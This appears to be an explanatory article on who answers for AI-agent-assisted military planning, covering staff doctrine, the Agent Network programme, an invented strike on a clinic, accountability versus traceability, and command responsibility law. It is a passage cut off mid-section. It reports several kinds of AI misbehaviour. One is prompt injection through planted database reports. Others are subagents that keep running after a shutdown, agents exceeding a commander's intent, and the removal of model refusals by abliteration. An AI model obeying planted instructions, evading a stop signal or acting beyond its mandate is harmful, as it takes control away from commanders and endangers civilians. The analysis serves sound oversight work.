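# Who answers for AI-assisted decisions in military and emergency planning

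## Command, planning staffs and AI agents

Military commanders usually plan with a staff, which collects information, works out what the force could do and drafts the orders. The commander then picks an option and gives the order. Armed forces have begun to hand parts of the staff's work to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose their own steps toward a goal, using tools, memory and sometimes other agents. A planning agent is an AI agent that proposes plans or carries out planning steps for a staff. Emergency services are starting to try similar tools to support the incident commander, the person in charge of the response at the scene.

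When an AI agent helps shape a plan, a commander approves the plan, staff officers should check it, a company supplies the software and a government buys it. If the plan goes wrong, who answers for the result depends partly on what authority each of them held beforehand, and partly on what "answering" means, since the word covers several things that do not always go together in practice.

### Commanders and their staffs

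Command authority is the legal power to give orders to a force or a response organisation and to direct its resources. According to the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), the Defence Act 1903 gives command of Australia's armed forces to the Chief of the Defence Force, who assigns some of that authority to other commanders, partly through formal letters to the heads of the services.

Armies give command to an individual, never to an institution or a group, and hold that individual responsible for what the unit does or fails to do. The wording on this point is nearly the same in the Australian text and the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019).

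A commander's staff gather information, draft plans and advise the commander. A staff officer may be senior and influential, and will often know more about a given problem than the commander does, but she lacks the legal authority to enforce an order. The U.S. Army treats this as a key difference between the two jobs. A commander can delegate some of this authority to her, and she may then decide and act in the commander's name in the areas the commander has specified.

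Soldiers usually speak of "command and control" together. NATO's definition, which Trabucco and Larsen (2025) quote in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, their study for the Danish armed forces, covers commanders' authority, responsibilities and activities in directing forces and carrying out orders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which adjusts them as events unfold. They also point out that the US definition does not specify who performs each function or how. An analyst can therefore describe a machine taking over a function before anyone has settled whether the rules permit it.

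The rules on command are fairly clear. Both the American and the Australian texts describe command as depending on actions that only humans can perform. Much staff work, however, consists of searching, sorting, calculating and drafting, and AI agents are used for these tasks.

### How a staff makes a plan

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which took effect that June, divides planning into seven steps. A joint operations planning group, drawn from the staff, does most of the planning.

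1. Initiation. A higher headquarters sends a directive, the planning group frames the problem, and the commander issues first guidance and warns subordinate units.
2. Mission analysis. The group works out what the task requires and what stands in the way. The commander takes part in person and validates the result.
3. Development of courses of action. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out the mission, which the staff prepare so that the commander can compare it with others. The group first works out what the enemy might do, then drafts its own side's options.
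4. Analysis. The staff refine each option, match forces to tasks and, if time permits, play the option through against the enemy's likely reactions in a wargame.
5. Validation and comparison of the options, with an assessment of risk.
6. The commander's decision.
7. Development of the operation plan, which turns the chosen option into something subordinate units can carry out.

The staff settle a great deal before the commander sees any options. Each draft option has to pass five tests: whether the force can do it, whether the likely gains justify the likely losses, whether it is complete and fits doctrine, whether it differs enough from the other options, and whether it accomplishes the mission. The planning group reworks or drops any option that fails, so the commander chooses only among options that other people have already screened.

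The commander also takes part several times before the decision. Under NATO's scheme, the commander issues guidance, validates the mission analysis, sets the criteria for selecting an option, and reviews the rough options while the group can still change them. By the sixth step she has been arguing with the planners for some time and ought to know where the plan is weak. Software that delivers three finished options a few minutes after the request can combine the first four steps into one, and those meetings disappear unless somebody puts them back.

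Military planners have long worked under time pressure. As a rule of thumb, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own decisions, leaving the rest for subordinates to plan. In an emergency, the commander may tell the planning group to develop a single course of action. American joint planning follows much the same process, judging by the chapter on it in the U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook*.

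### From decision support to agents

Computers have helped staffs for decades. A decision support system is software that analyses information or recommends options while a person formally decides. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sorts military uses into three kinds. Descriptive uses collect and display data from many sources, predictive uses look for patterns in past data to estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive uses recommend a course of action. Armed forces already rely heavily on such systems. Trabucco and Larsen found AI decision support deeply integrated into command tools. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the US military uses one such system, the Maven Smart System, in every combatant command.

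Machines recommended plans before AI agents did, but agents reach their recommendations in a new way.

Richard and colleagues distinguish the model, which interprets and reasons, from the agent, which is the model together with the software around it (a memory, a set of tools and a control loop). A user gives the agent a goal, and the model proposes a first step, perhaps a search of an intelligence database. The surrounding software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which uses it to propose the next step. The agent may also call other software to compute a route, save a note for a later session, or start a second agent on part of the problem and read its report. The loop runs until the model produces an answer. Nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance, because the agent is designed to let the user state a goal without specifying the procedure.

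Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and some older systems have a little of it. A system that has a lot of it differs from conventional decision support in several ways that bear on responsibility:

- It decides for itself which sources to query, so two requests that look alike may draw on different evidence.
- Its stock of tools and data connections can grow after the armed forces have certified it.
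- It keeps information across sessions and shift changes. The system that planned on Monday is, in a practical sense, a slightly different system by Friday.
- It may change its priorities as the situation changes, without a fresh instruction.
- It can hand subtasks to other agents in ordinary language, and one agent's report becomes the next one's input.

Small variations also build up over a run. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and each step has a 95 per cent chance of matching an earlier run if all the steps before it matched. The chance that the whole run matches is then 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. After the first difference, the later steps start from different inputs, and the runs can drift further apart. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence about an agent's next run than it would be about a calculator's next result.

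Of the items above, the choice of sources deserves the most attention. Richard and colleagues use a framework from the command theorists David Alberts and Richard Hayes, which describes any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. They argue that an agent that selects its own sources has acquired decision rights, because the selection determines what information the commander will reason from. Fielding such a system changes all three parts of the arrangement, "often without an explicit organizational decision to do so." The choice of sources passes from the intelligence section to the software when people start using the tool.

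That argument rests on reasoning about how agents work. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts, but they ran no trials of agents. Classified programmes may also have dealt with problems that do not appear in public documents. Still, the step about decision rights needs little empirical support, because if an agent chooses what to read, its advice will leave out whatever it did not read.

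### Agent Network

The United States has announced a system of this kind in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, an official release from the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense). MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, dates the announcement to 25 June 2026. Agents are to scan defence intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The declared purposes are battle management, decision support and targeting, and MeriTalk also lists operational planning.

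The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The main companies are Palantir, which already supplies Maven, and Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates agents. Agent Network is the second of seven "pace-setting" projects under the department's AI strategy. Another of the seven, Enterprise Agents, concerns office processes. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (March 2026) reported that the department was giving Google's agents to its workforce of three million, starting on unclassified networks.

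The Department of War says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". It also promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development and fielding. It published no accuracy figures with the announcement.

The assurance that a commander is in charge of every decision may well be true, but it covers only the moment of choice. In the preceding hours, AI agents may have selected which reports to read, which developments to treat as critical and which options to draw up. The commander may therefore have had no say in which options were available.

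Some also doubt that anyone can monitor as many of these systems as are now planned. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an anonymous Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct part in Agent Network said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The outlet's own summary was that governing them all will be "nearly impossible". This official was the only one cited on the point and was speaking about the department as a whole. In the same report, Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company and edits a publication about agents, said the danger is a "confident" agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". He thinks the speed is real because he has seen such systems do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon.

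Defense One also cites a more theoretical worry from Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive at the software company SAP. Sikka argued in July 2025 that a language model can do only so much computation for each unit of text it produces, so it must go wrong on tasks that need more. This limit is less severe for an agent than for a model alone, because an agent can pass heavy calculations to ordinary software. Other failures probably matter more, since an agent can fail a staff badly on a task that involves no difficult computation.

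### The river-crossing example

The following invented case closely resembles the planning scenario that Richard and colleagues use, in which an agent drafts courses of action for a campaign and delegates the strike options to a subagent.

A staff asks a planning agent for a plan to stop an enemy river crossing within 12 hours. The agent searches the systems it can access and proposes three courses of action. The one it recommends includes strikes on 40 targets. One target is listed as a supply depot. The building was once a depot but has been a clinic for two years, and a database that the agent did not query contains a note saying so. Two staff officers have 60 minutes to check the target list. The commander then approves the plan in five minutes, and the force carries it out and hits the clinic.

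A second version is the same up to the approval. After that, the agent rather than a staff officer sends the tasking messages, which order particular units to strike particular targets.

If the two officers split the list, each has 20 targets and three minutes per target. If both check every target, each has a minute and a half per target. That may be enough to confirm that the coordinates match the description on the list, but it is hardly enough to consider whether the description is two years out of date, particularly when nothing on the page gives them reason to doubt it. The commander's five minutes come to seven and a half seconds per target, so a sensible commander would look at the overall plan and rely on her officers for the details.

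NATO's rule of thumb is that a headquarters with 12 hours available should decide within about four, so an hour for checking targets is not absurdly short. Nobody in the example breaks an obvious rule. The officers use the time they have, the commander relies on a staff check, and the agent returns what it was asked for.

A human staff could have made the same mistake. Intelligence officers also overlook databases, and a tired officer working against a 12-hour limit might have copied the word "depot" from an old list. But an investigator could then ask the officer who compiled the list why she left out the other database, which she either knew about or should have known about. In the river-crossing example, there is no such person to ask. The nearest candidates are the officer who wrote the request, the engineers who connected the agent to some databases and perhaps not to others, the two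 checkers, and the commander. Each of them can truthfully say that they did not decide to leave out that database.

### What it can mean to answer for a decision

"Who is responsible for the clinic?" sounds like one question. People who ask it may have any of at least six things in mind.

| Sense | What it depends on | Who judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the role | Holding the post when the harm occurred | Superiors, and the holder of the post | A duty to own the failure and put it right |
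| Moral responsibility | Control over what happened, and knowledge of the facts that mattered (or fault in not knowing them) | Anyone; it needs no office | Blame, guilt, apology |
| Accountability | A duty to explain the decision to a body that can judge it | A superior, an inquiry, a parliament, a court | An adverse finding and its consequences |
| Criminal or civil liability | The elements of an offence or a legal wrong | A court | Punishment or compensation |
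| Discipline | A breach of military duty or service rules | A commander or a service tribunal | Reprimand, loss of rank, removal from the post |
| Responsibility of the state | A breach of international law by the state's armed forces or other organs | Other states and international courts | Reparation |

The role is the easiest to apply. The Australian Defence Force holds commanders accountable for what happens while they are in command, "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault." By that standard, the commander in the river-crossing example answers for the clinic, whether the list came from an agent, a captain or any other source.

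The Australian text uses a 2017 US raid on al-Qaeda in Yemen to illustrate the conduct the Australian Defence Force expects. An American serviceman died in the raid, an aircraft was destroyed, and there were civilian casualties, which the military put at between four and 12. As criticism grew, the head of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said in public testimony that he was responsible for the mission and accepted responsibility for the losses. The text mentions no penalty. It defines accountability as accepting the outcomes of action or inaction, and adds that accountability is mostly not about punishment, since most errors come from misunderstanding or from a gap between what people can do and what others expect of them.

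Outsiders usually want more than that definition includes. If accountability means a duty to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, a commander who accepts blame has at most begun to meet that duty. Someone else must be able to ask questions, find the answers inadequate and act on that judgment. In testifying, the general gave the public an explanation and accepted responsibility. Whether this amounted to accountability in the fuller sense depends on what the people listening could do about it, and whether they did it.

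Moral and criminal responsibility work differently again, because both normally depend on fault. The Australian text includes both a standard attached to the commander's post and a criminal one. As the holder of a post, the commander answers regardless of what she knew. Under the criminal code that the text summarises, she answers for a subordinate's war crime only if she knew of it or was reckless about it, and then failed to take the reasonable steps within her power. A commander can therefore fail the first standard completely and be innocent under the second. An official can safely say "the commander is responsible" about nearly any AI system, because the statement is true of the commander's role and does not establish guilt.

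Discipline falls somewhere in between. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who will lose her command if a negligent collision happens while she is asleep in her cabin, although nobody thinks she steered the ship. In Filler's reading, navies remove leaders who did not build a crew able to act responsibly without them, rather than punishing leaders for every failure. Applied to the river crossing, that standard would shift attention from the five-minute approval to earlier, more routine matters, such as whether the commander had ever made sure that somebody knew which databases the agent could search.

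A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. If the strike broke international law, the state whose forces carried it out may owe reparation even if every officer involved acted reasonably given what they knew. This kind of responsibility may matter most to the people who used the clinic, and it is also the kind there is least reason to discuss in commanders' manuals.

### Why a log is not enough

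Defence ministries and suppliers often answer worries about responsibility by saying that the system logs every query and click, so investigators can always reconstruct what happened. Filler objects that this confuses traceability with accountability. Traceability is a technical property that lets someone use logs and data histories to work out how a system reached an output, whereas accountability is a moral and legal condition in which a human being has to answer for the consequences.

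Traceability and accountability can exist without each other. If the river-crossing agent keeps a perfect log on a classified network, but the ministry opens no inquiry and no court or parliamentary committee can obtain the file, every step is traceable but nobody is held to account. Courts martial were holding officers to account long before computers existed, using written orders and witnesses.

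Filler argues that AI systems can leave a better record of decisions than people do, because human decisions under stress are also opaque and memory is unreliable. He sees an audit trail as evidence for holding a commander to account, not as an excuse for her. This seems right but incomplete. In the river-crossing example, the log would show how long the approval took, which people tend to misremember in their own favour.

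The log would help less with the central mistake, because it records what the agent did, and the mistake was a query the agent never made. Only an investigator who already knew that the other database existed, and that it covered that district, would notice the gap. The task is harder when several agents work together. Richard and colleagues note that some behaviour appears only when the components run together and is hard to attribute to any one of them. An investigator might read the full record of how the strike subagent passed "depot" to the agent coordinating the plan and still be unable to say which component, or whose design choice, let the old label through.

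Even with a complete log, no one can be held accountable unless the log reaches someone with the power to demand an explanation and it was a particular person's job to give one.

### Authority can be delegated, responsibility cannot

Armed forces have long held the commander responsible. Officers are taught that they can delegate authority but not responsibility, though the official wording is a little more careful. The Australian Defence Force allows commanders to delegate "some or all of the responsibility for the tasks" that a mission requires, but they keep overall responsibility. The U.S. Army likewise lets commanders delegate authority, including to their staffs, but they keep overall accountability for what their commands do.

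A commander who delegates authority to another person remains accountable, and the person who receives it becomes accountable too. In Australia, accountability extends to every member of the force. If a commander lets a staff officer send orders in her name and the officer sends a bad one, the officer answers for the order, and the commander answers both for the order and for having trusted that officer with it.

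Filler applies the rule unchanged to machines. He argues that commanders remain responsible when they hand execution to subordinates, automated systems or decision support tools. He also argues that their burden grows as the tools become more capable, because they have to state their intent more precisely and understand the limits of what they use. This account of what the role demands is hard to fault, because if an army accepted "the software chose it" as an excuse, people would soon use it often.

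The rule that commanders answer for what they delegate developed among people, and part of it stops working when the delegate is an AI agent. No one can court-martial a planning agent, reprimand it or call it before an inquiry in any way that matters to it. That leaves only the commander to answer, and she is further from the mistake than the agent. The rule also depends on the commander knowing that she is delegating. Australian commanders have to use considered judgement about how much authority to delegate, which they can hardly do if they don't notice that they are delegating a choice.

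The two versions of the river crossing differ on this point. In the second, the agent sends orders to units, which a staff officer may do only with a commander's authorisation, and it is fairly easy to see that authority has moved and to ask who moved it. In the first, the agent only gives advice and no authority to give orders has moved, but by leaving one database unread, the agent still determines what the commander will believe about the building.

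## What a commander delegates to a planning agent

A staff can assign an agent several kinds of work that fall between giving advice and sending orders. The table ranks four of them by how much the agent has decided before a person acts.

| Task given to the agent | What a person still decides | What the agent has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving information | What the material means and what to do about it | Which sources to search, what to show and in what order |
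| Proposing options | Which option to take, or whether to ask for others | Which options to draw up, how they rank and what each assumes |
| Preparing orders for signature | Whether to sign, and what to change first | Which unit does what, when, and in what words |
| Issuing tasks within set limits | The purpose and the limits, in advance | Each individual task, and whether it falls within the limits |

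*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) uses a similar five-level scale. As a system moves up the scale, people keep their authority but exercise it earlier, through design choices and advance permissions. Annett and Giordano work at the US National Defense University, but the views are their own.

The first version of the river crossing belongs at "proposing options", but the mistake happened during retrieval, when the agent left a database unread. Retrieval can do as much damage as any other delegated task if people build on what comes back, even though it looks like the safest one to delegate. In one of the scenarios that Richard and colleagues use, an agent maintains the shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. It chooses which sensors to query to fill gaps in that picture, so it also determines what counts as a gap. When the watch changes, it passes on its inferences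 and observations without marking which is which, so the relieving officer cannot tell a radar contact from a guess made the previous night.

When an agent drafts the options, the main difficulty is noticing what is missing. If it offers three courses of action, the commander can reject them all and ask for more, but she can't easily spot a fourth that the agent dropped. Annett and Giordano write that early intelligence and surveillance systems have already narrowed people's options before any human review, though they give no example.

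A draft order contains many more small decisions than an option does. The commander may have agreed to block the crossing and strike the depot, and the draft then names the unit that fires, the time, and the conditions for calling the strike off. She adopts all of these decisions when she signs. Investigators can later compare the agent's draft with the signed text to see what a person changed.

The second version of the river crossing belongs in the bottom row of the table, because the agent sends the tasking messages within limits set by the approved plan. Those limits allow the agent to order a unit to strike the building, because the commander approved a list that included it. If a staff officer had sent the order instead, that officer would have had one more chance, though a slim one, to ask about the building.

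Limits on an agent are also hard to write. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reallocates units across a theatre. It might propose moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack starts. A rule that allows the agent to reassign units allows both. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorisation for AI agents, notes that it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to constrain which resources it can reach. But a commander cares about consequences, such as whether the attack loses its cover, and a list of permitted tools and databases can't specify those.

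### The mission command analogy

In mission command, the superior states the purpose and limits, and subordinates choose the means. NATO's definition, quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, calls for "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The idea goes back to Prussian reforms of the 19th century, and most Western armies aspire to it.

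Some officers think it also covers machines. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Commanders already rely on subordinates whose reasoning they cannot inspect.
2. Clear intent and firm limits make that reliance acceptable.
3. An AI agent can receive an intent and work within limits.
4. So commanders can command agents in the same way.

Eric Steele, a US Air Force officer, described an early form of this delegation in a 2020 paper summarised in a US Army reading list. He suggested that commanders could give swarms of aerial robots mission-type orders in the form of algorithms.

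Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the Pentagon should stop telling people to "use" AI and should place today's agents under commanders, qualify them on real missions and trust them according to how they perform when cut off from headquarters. He is a cyber officer in the US Air Force, writing in a personal capacity. Since 2023 he has run what he calls a task force in his basement, made up of dozens of agents that look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it, even when he cannot be reached.

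Nichols accepts that an agent does not become answerable for what follows, as a person does when a commander orders them into a position. He concludes that commanders "must own every authority and risk". He would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical force, so he would not field the second version of the river crossing. He also admits that running agents in his basement is different from war. When they fail, he loses money, and nobody audits him.

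#### Relying on reasoning one cannot inspect

Commanders rely on people whose reasoning they cannot inspect, but they can judge those people by their records, since an officer who has planned a difficult operation well can usually manage a simple one. Nichols himself cites evidence that this inference fails for agents. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He therefore wants the armed forces to certify agents task by task, which is a sensible but limited measure.

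However, planning is hard to certify. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College Press, points out that nobody can know in advance whether a course of action will work. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. The same is true of plans that people write, which is one reason armies emphasize common training. With an AI system, Pfaff thinks, trust depends almost entirely on how well the output fits the user's own experience. Most officers would therefore have little reason to question the word "depot".

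#### Clear intent and firm limits

Commander's intent is one of seven principles of mission command, according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, an American military base that reported on the revision of the Army's manual. The others are competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The analogy draws mainly on two of the seven. Shared understanding matters a great deal in the river-crossing example. A lieutenant would know without being told that the commander does not want to hit a clinic, and a current AI model would probably say the same if asked. But the lieutenant might also know that the building records for that district are out of date, because everyone at the headquarters complains about them.

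In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone (2026) doubts that people can reliably convey intent to a machine in ordinary language. Programmers designed programming languages to instruct computers, whereas natural languages evolved for dealings between people, some of them rivals, and leave plenty of room for ambiguity and deception. Armies have long built protocols to work around this. Freestone thinks some of those protocols would also make agents safer, but that even an agent as reliable as human conversation would be unsuited to high-stakes tasks.

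He accepts AI for low-stakes work such as summarising, querying and translating, and advises against it for tasks that need a lot of trust or autonomous decisions. That distinction is hard to maintain in a headquarters. A query about a building becomes high-stakes if somebody puts the answer on a target list, and the agent that runs the query may have no information about how the answer will be used.

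Richard and colleagues describe a second problem with ordinary language. An agent receives both the commander's instructions and the documents it retrieves as text. Security researchers have shown that a model may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. An enemy who can get a report into the right database might therefore give orders to the agent, which is much harder to do to a staff officer.

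#### Initiative that looks like error

Under mission command, commanders expect subordinates who understand their intent to adapt the plan, and an agent may do the same. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent keeps plans consistent across strategic, operational and tactical headquarters and reorders priorities as events unfold. It may reorder them because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread what the commander wanted. The two cases look identical from outside, and each change creates new tasks for the units below.

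Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, use the term "insubordination by algorithm" for a system that exceeds the commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or anticipated. This is too broad as a general description. A captain who finds an unguarded bridge and seizes it has also done something nobody anticipated, and her superiors will probably praise her. The commander's problem is that she can't readily tell whether an unanticipated action serves her intent or exceeds it.

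### What a subordinate has that an agent lacks

Critics of the analogy usually point out that a human subordinate knows the law, can refuse an unlawful order and can be punished. Some of these objections are stronger than others.

The argument about knowledge is the weakest. *Applying Ethics in an Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, a 2024 thesis by Dash Dalrymple on the same U.S. Army list, holds that AI cannot comprehend principles such as military necessity and proportionality. But one can at least test whether a given model can apply those principles well enough, and the answer may change as models improve. Nichols proposes training models on the law of war and having certifying officials check each model before a unit receives it.

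Dalrymple argues that handing decisions to AI removes a check that human subordinates provide, because they can refuse an unethical order. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, suggest that a future robot with AI might be able to restore this check by refusing an order that appeared manifestly unlawful, and they ask whether it should.

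Commercial models already refuse some requests, and Nichols treats many of these refusals as a defect. He removes them from his own models by abliteration because he thinks vendors add them to limit their liability or satisfy a foreign government. He suggests that military engineers could do the same while training the model on the law of war. A cyber unit has good reasons to want this, but it lets the force decide what its agents will refuse. Officers who wanted an unlawful strike could then seek to have the model's refusal removed. They cannot remove a lieutenant's ability to refuse, and her refusal is a useful safeguard because her superiors do not control it.

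In the river-crossing example, a willingness to refuse bad orders would not have saved the clinic. The harm came from a factual error, and nothing on the list looked unlawful, so neither a scrupulous officer nor a scrupulous agent had reason to object.

Nichols and his critics largely agree that a commander can withdraw an agent from a mission but cannot punish it. Nichols adds that many agents may run on copies of the same model, so a flaw in it, unlike one soldier's lapse, can appear in all of them at once. He also sees a benefit in this, because engineers who find the flaw can correct it in every copy.

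Mission command for agents would therefore differ from mission command for people. The commander would bear full responsibility for more subordinates than before, with fewer colleagues to share it. Nichols acknowledges this and sees it as the reason agents need commanders. It could equally be a reason to give each commander fewer agents, or less consequential ones.

### The National Defense University alternative

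In a 2025 essay, Annett and Giordano respond to an InfoWorld article by Yasmeen Ahmad about commercial databases that become "active reasoning engines". They reject the commercial model of "autonomous agents as primary drivers" as fundamentally inappropriate for military command. They argue that businesses want to deploy systems quickly, whereas armed forces have to verify a system and be able to justify what it does. A commander is also valuable partly because she can slow things down, and if two opposing sides both tune their agents for speed, the agents might react to each other faster than anyone can follow.

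Like Filler, they think traceability is not enough, and they add that tracing a recommendation to its sources does not provide a moral reason to act on it.

They propose replacing the commercial model with Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, in which AI supplies speed, scale and prediction and people supply context, judgement and accountability. Their 2026 essay adds mandatory human approval at fixed points as a situation escalates, transparent system outputs, and decision logs that others could audit. Commanders would also adjust the system's autonomy to the mission, with more human involvement where the risk is high.

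Annett and Giordano give a reasonable account of what commanders should want, but they do not say where the checkpoints should fall or how long a person should have at each, and they report no trial. In the river crossing, people already carry out checks before the strike, and the force still hits the clinic. Their remark about options narrowing before human review suggests that checking the agent's choice of sources might have helped more than checking the final plan.

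### Agents that start other agents

A planning agent may start other agents, though both users and critics of the analogy tend to picture a commander with only one agent under her. Suppose that in the river-crossing example the planning agent starts a subagent to draw up the strikes, and that subagent starts another to look up what each building is and choose the database to use. The commander authorised the planning agent, and at some point engineers decided that agents could start others. But nobody authorised this last agent to identify the buildings, and the commander may not know it exists.

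*Overlaying Governance* lists kinds of delegation that a system could enforce in such chains. An agent might act for someone without restriction, only under stated conditions, or only with the approval of several people. A chain might also be limited to a fixed number of steps, but this does little to limit the number of agents. If every agent starts three more, a chain of three steps produces 39 subagents (3 + 9 + 27), and a chain of five produces 363.

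*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at each step, so that a subagent receives only the permissions its task needs and no agent can pass on more authority than it has. The system should also recheck authorisation at every sensitive action, because a request from another agent does not prove that anyone approved it. In the second version of the river crossing, this check would catch an agent that tried to task a unit outside the plan.

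Narrow permissions are good security, but they could make the original mistake more likely. A subagent allowed to read only the databases its task seems to need might be unable to open the one that mentions the clinic. Whoever sets the permissions therefore decides what the commander can find out, perhaps months before anyone plans a river crossing.

A chain of agents can also be harder to stop than to start. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but its subagents keep running, with no one monitoring or controlling them. For example, a commander might call off strikes and her staff might shut down the planning agent, but a subagent could keep sending messages to units. To prevent this, a stop signal must reach every agent in the chain, so the system has to keep track of them all.

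In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) doubt that a user can reasonably be expected to audit an agent many steps down the chain. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down or halt and ask a person for renewed authority. The first option does not transfer easily to a headquarters, because any liability would really fall on a company or a ministry behind the agent. Halting to ask does work, but each halt uses up some of the time that the staff hoped to save.

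### Losing track of who decided

Even when every agent in a chain has proper authority, it can be unclear where a bad decision came from. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system with separate subagents for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns sound work, but the strike plan may assume that friendly forces will be in one place at a certain hour, while the supply plan assumes they will be somewhere else. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the fault, because it appears only when the coordinating agent combines their work.

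In a human staff, the supply and strike planners would probably have found the clash by talking to each other. Once the coordinating agent does this work, the planners no longer have those conversations or check each other's plans in them. There may also be fewer people to notice a clash. Pfaff cites a Georgetown University report that AI let the fire support section of a US Army corps do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War.

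An error can also gain authority from each agent that relays it, as Richard and colleagues describe, although whether it grows or fades depends largely on how the agents are connected. In the river crossing, the subagent that looks up buildings might report "supply depot, according to an old list". The strike subagent might shorten this to "supply depot", and the planning agent might present it to the commander as an enemy logistics site. Each agent fairly summarizes the text it received, but the commander's version omits the only clue that the information was old.

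Better records would help with some of this. Richard and colleagues want a record of each handover, including who granted authority to whom and what resulted. Nichols wants the armed forces to count the subagents their agents start and the taskings those agents generate that no human wrote. With that count, a commander would at least know how much is being done in her name.

Alliances make the problem worse. In the coalition scenario, each country runs its own agent under its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority, and a coalition agent combines their reports, which are summaries in ordinary language. Connecting another country's system moves the boundary between national systems, which had also determined what each country was answerable for. Engineers see the connection as a technical integration, and no national authority decides to move the boundary.

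In a hypothetical coalition operation, one country's agent reports that a building is a depot and that the country's officers have not cleared it for attack. The coalition agent leaves out the lack of clearance, and another country's forces strike the building. The first country can truthfully say that it never cleared the target, and the second that it relied on the shared picture. Because orders in this scenario still run through national chains of command, a commander in the second country approved the strike and can be asked about it. But she may not have been allowed to read the original report, because the first country's secrecy rules cover it.

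## Command responsibility for the crimes of subordinates

In the coalition example, the commander approved the strike herself. International criminal law can also punish a commander for crimes her subordinates committed without her order or approval, if she failed to act. Lawyers call this command responsibility, or superior responsibility when they include civilian superiors. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes it as the responsibility of a superior who does nothing to prevent or punish war crimes by subordinates, and regards the rule as customary law in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

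Command responsibility is much narrower than the similarly named army rule that a commander answers for whatever her unit does. It can lead to a conviction for murder or rape, so prosecutors have to prove several things about the commander and her subordinates.

### How the doctrine developed

Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, the laws and rights of war applied to militias and volunteer corps only if they met certain conditions, including having a commander "responsible for his subordinates". But the regulations provided no penalty for a commander who let his troops commit crimes.

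After the Second World War, a US military commission in Manila tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while his soldiers committed atrocities against prisoners and civilians. Prosecutors charged him with failing in his duty to control his troops and so permitting their crimes. The commission convicted him, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. The court did not settle how much Yamashita had to know to be guilty, and lawyers still argue about whether he was hanged for crimes he knew nothing about.

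American judges at Nuremberg soon applied a narrower standard. In the High Command case, they required a "personal dereliction" by the commander. This meant showing that his own act had led directly to the crime, or that his failure to supervise amounted to criminal negligence, which they described as a "wanton, immoral disregard" of what his subordinates were doing.

States wrote the doctrine into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Under *Article 86* (1977), a subordinate's breach does not absolve his superiors of responsibility if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Their responsibility may be "penal or disciplinary". Article 87 also requires commanders to make sure that their subordinates know the law, and to prevent, suppress and report breaches. The ICRC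 counts even a junior leader with only a few subordinates as a commander.

These duties are broader than criminal liability. As the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* points out, a commander can violate the law of war through conduct that would not be a war crime at the International Criminal Court (ICC).

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which states adopted in 1998 to create the International Criminal Court, contains the most detailed version of the doctrine. States have incorporated it unevenly into national law. In guidelines from 2016, the Case Matrix Network, which helps lawyers work on international crimes, counted at least 16 member states of the court that had adopted all or many of the requirements for military commanders. At least 50 others had various provisions for punishing commanders.

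### What a prosecutor has to prove

#### A superior with effective control

Effective control is a superior's real ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. The leading case concerns crimes against Bosnian Serb detainees at the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. Prosecutors at the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, alleged that Zejnil Delalić had authority over the camp as a coordinator of local forces and later as the commander of a tactical group. The trial judges acquitted him because he did not have enough command and control over the camp and its guards. They convicted Zdravko Mucić, who they found was the camp's commander in practice.

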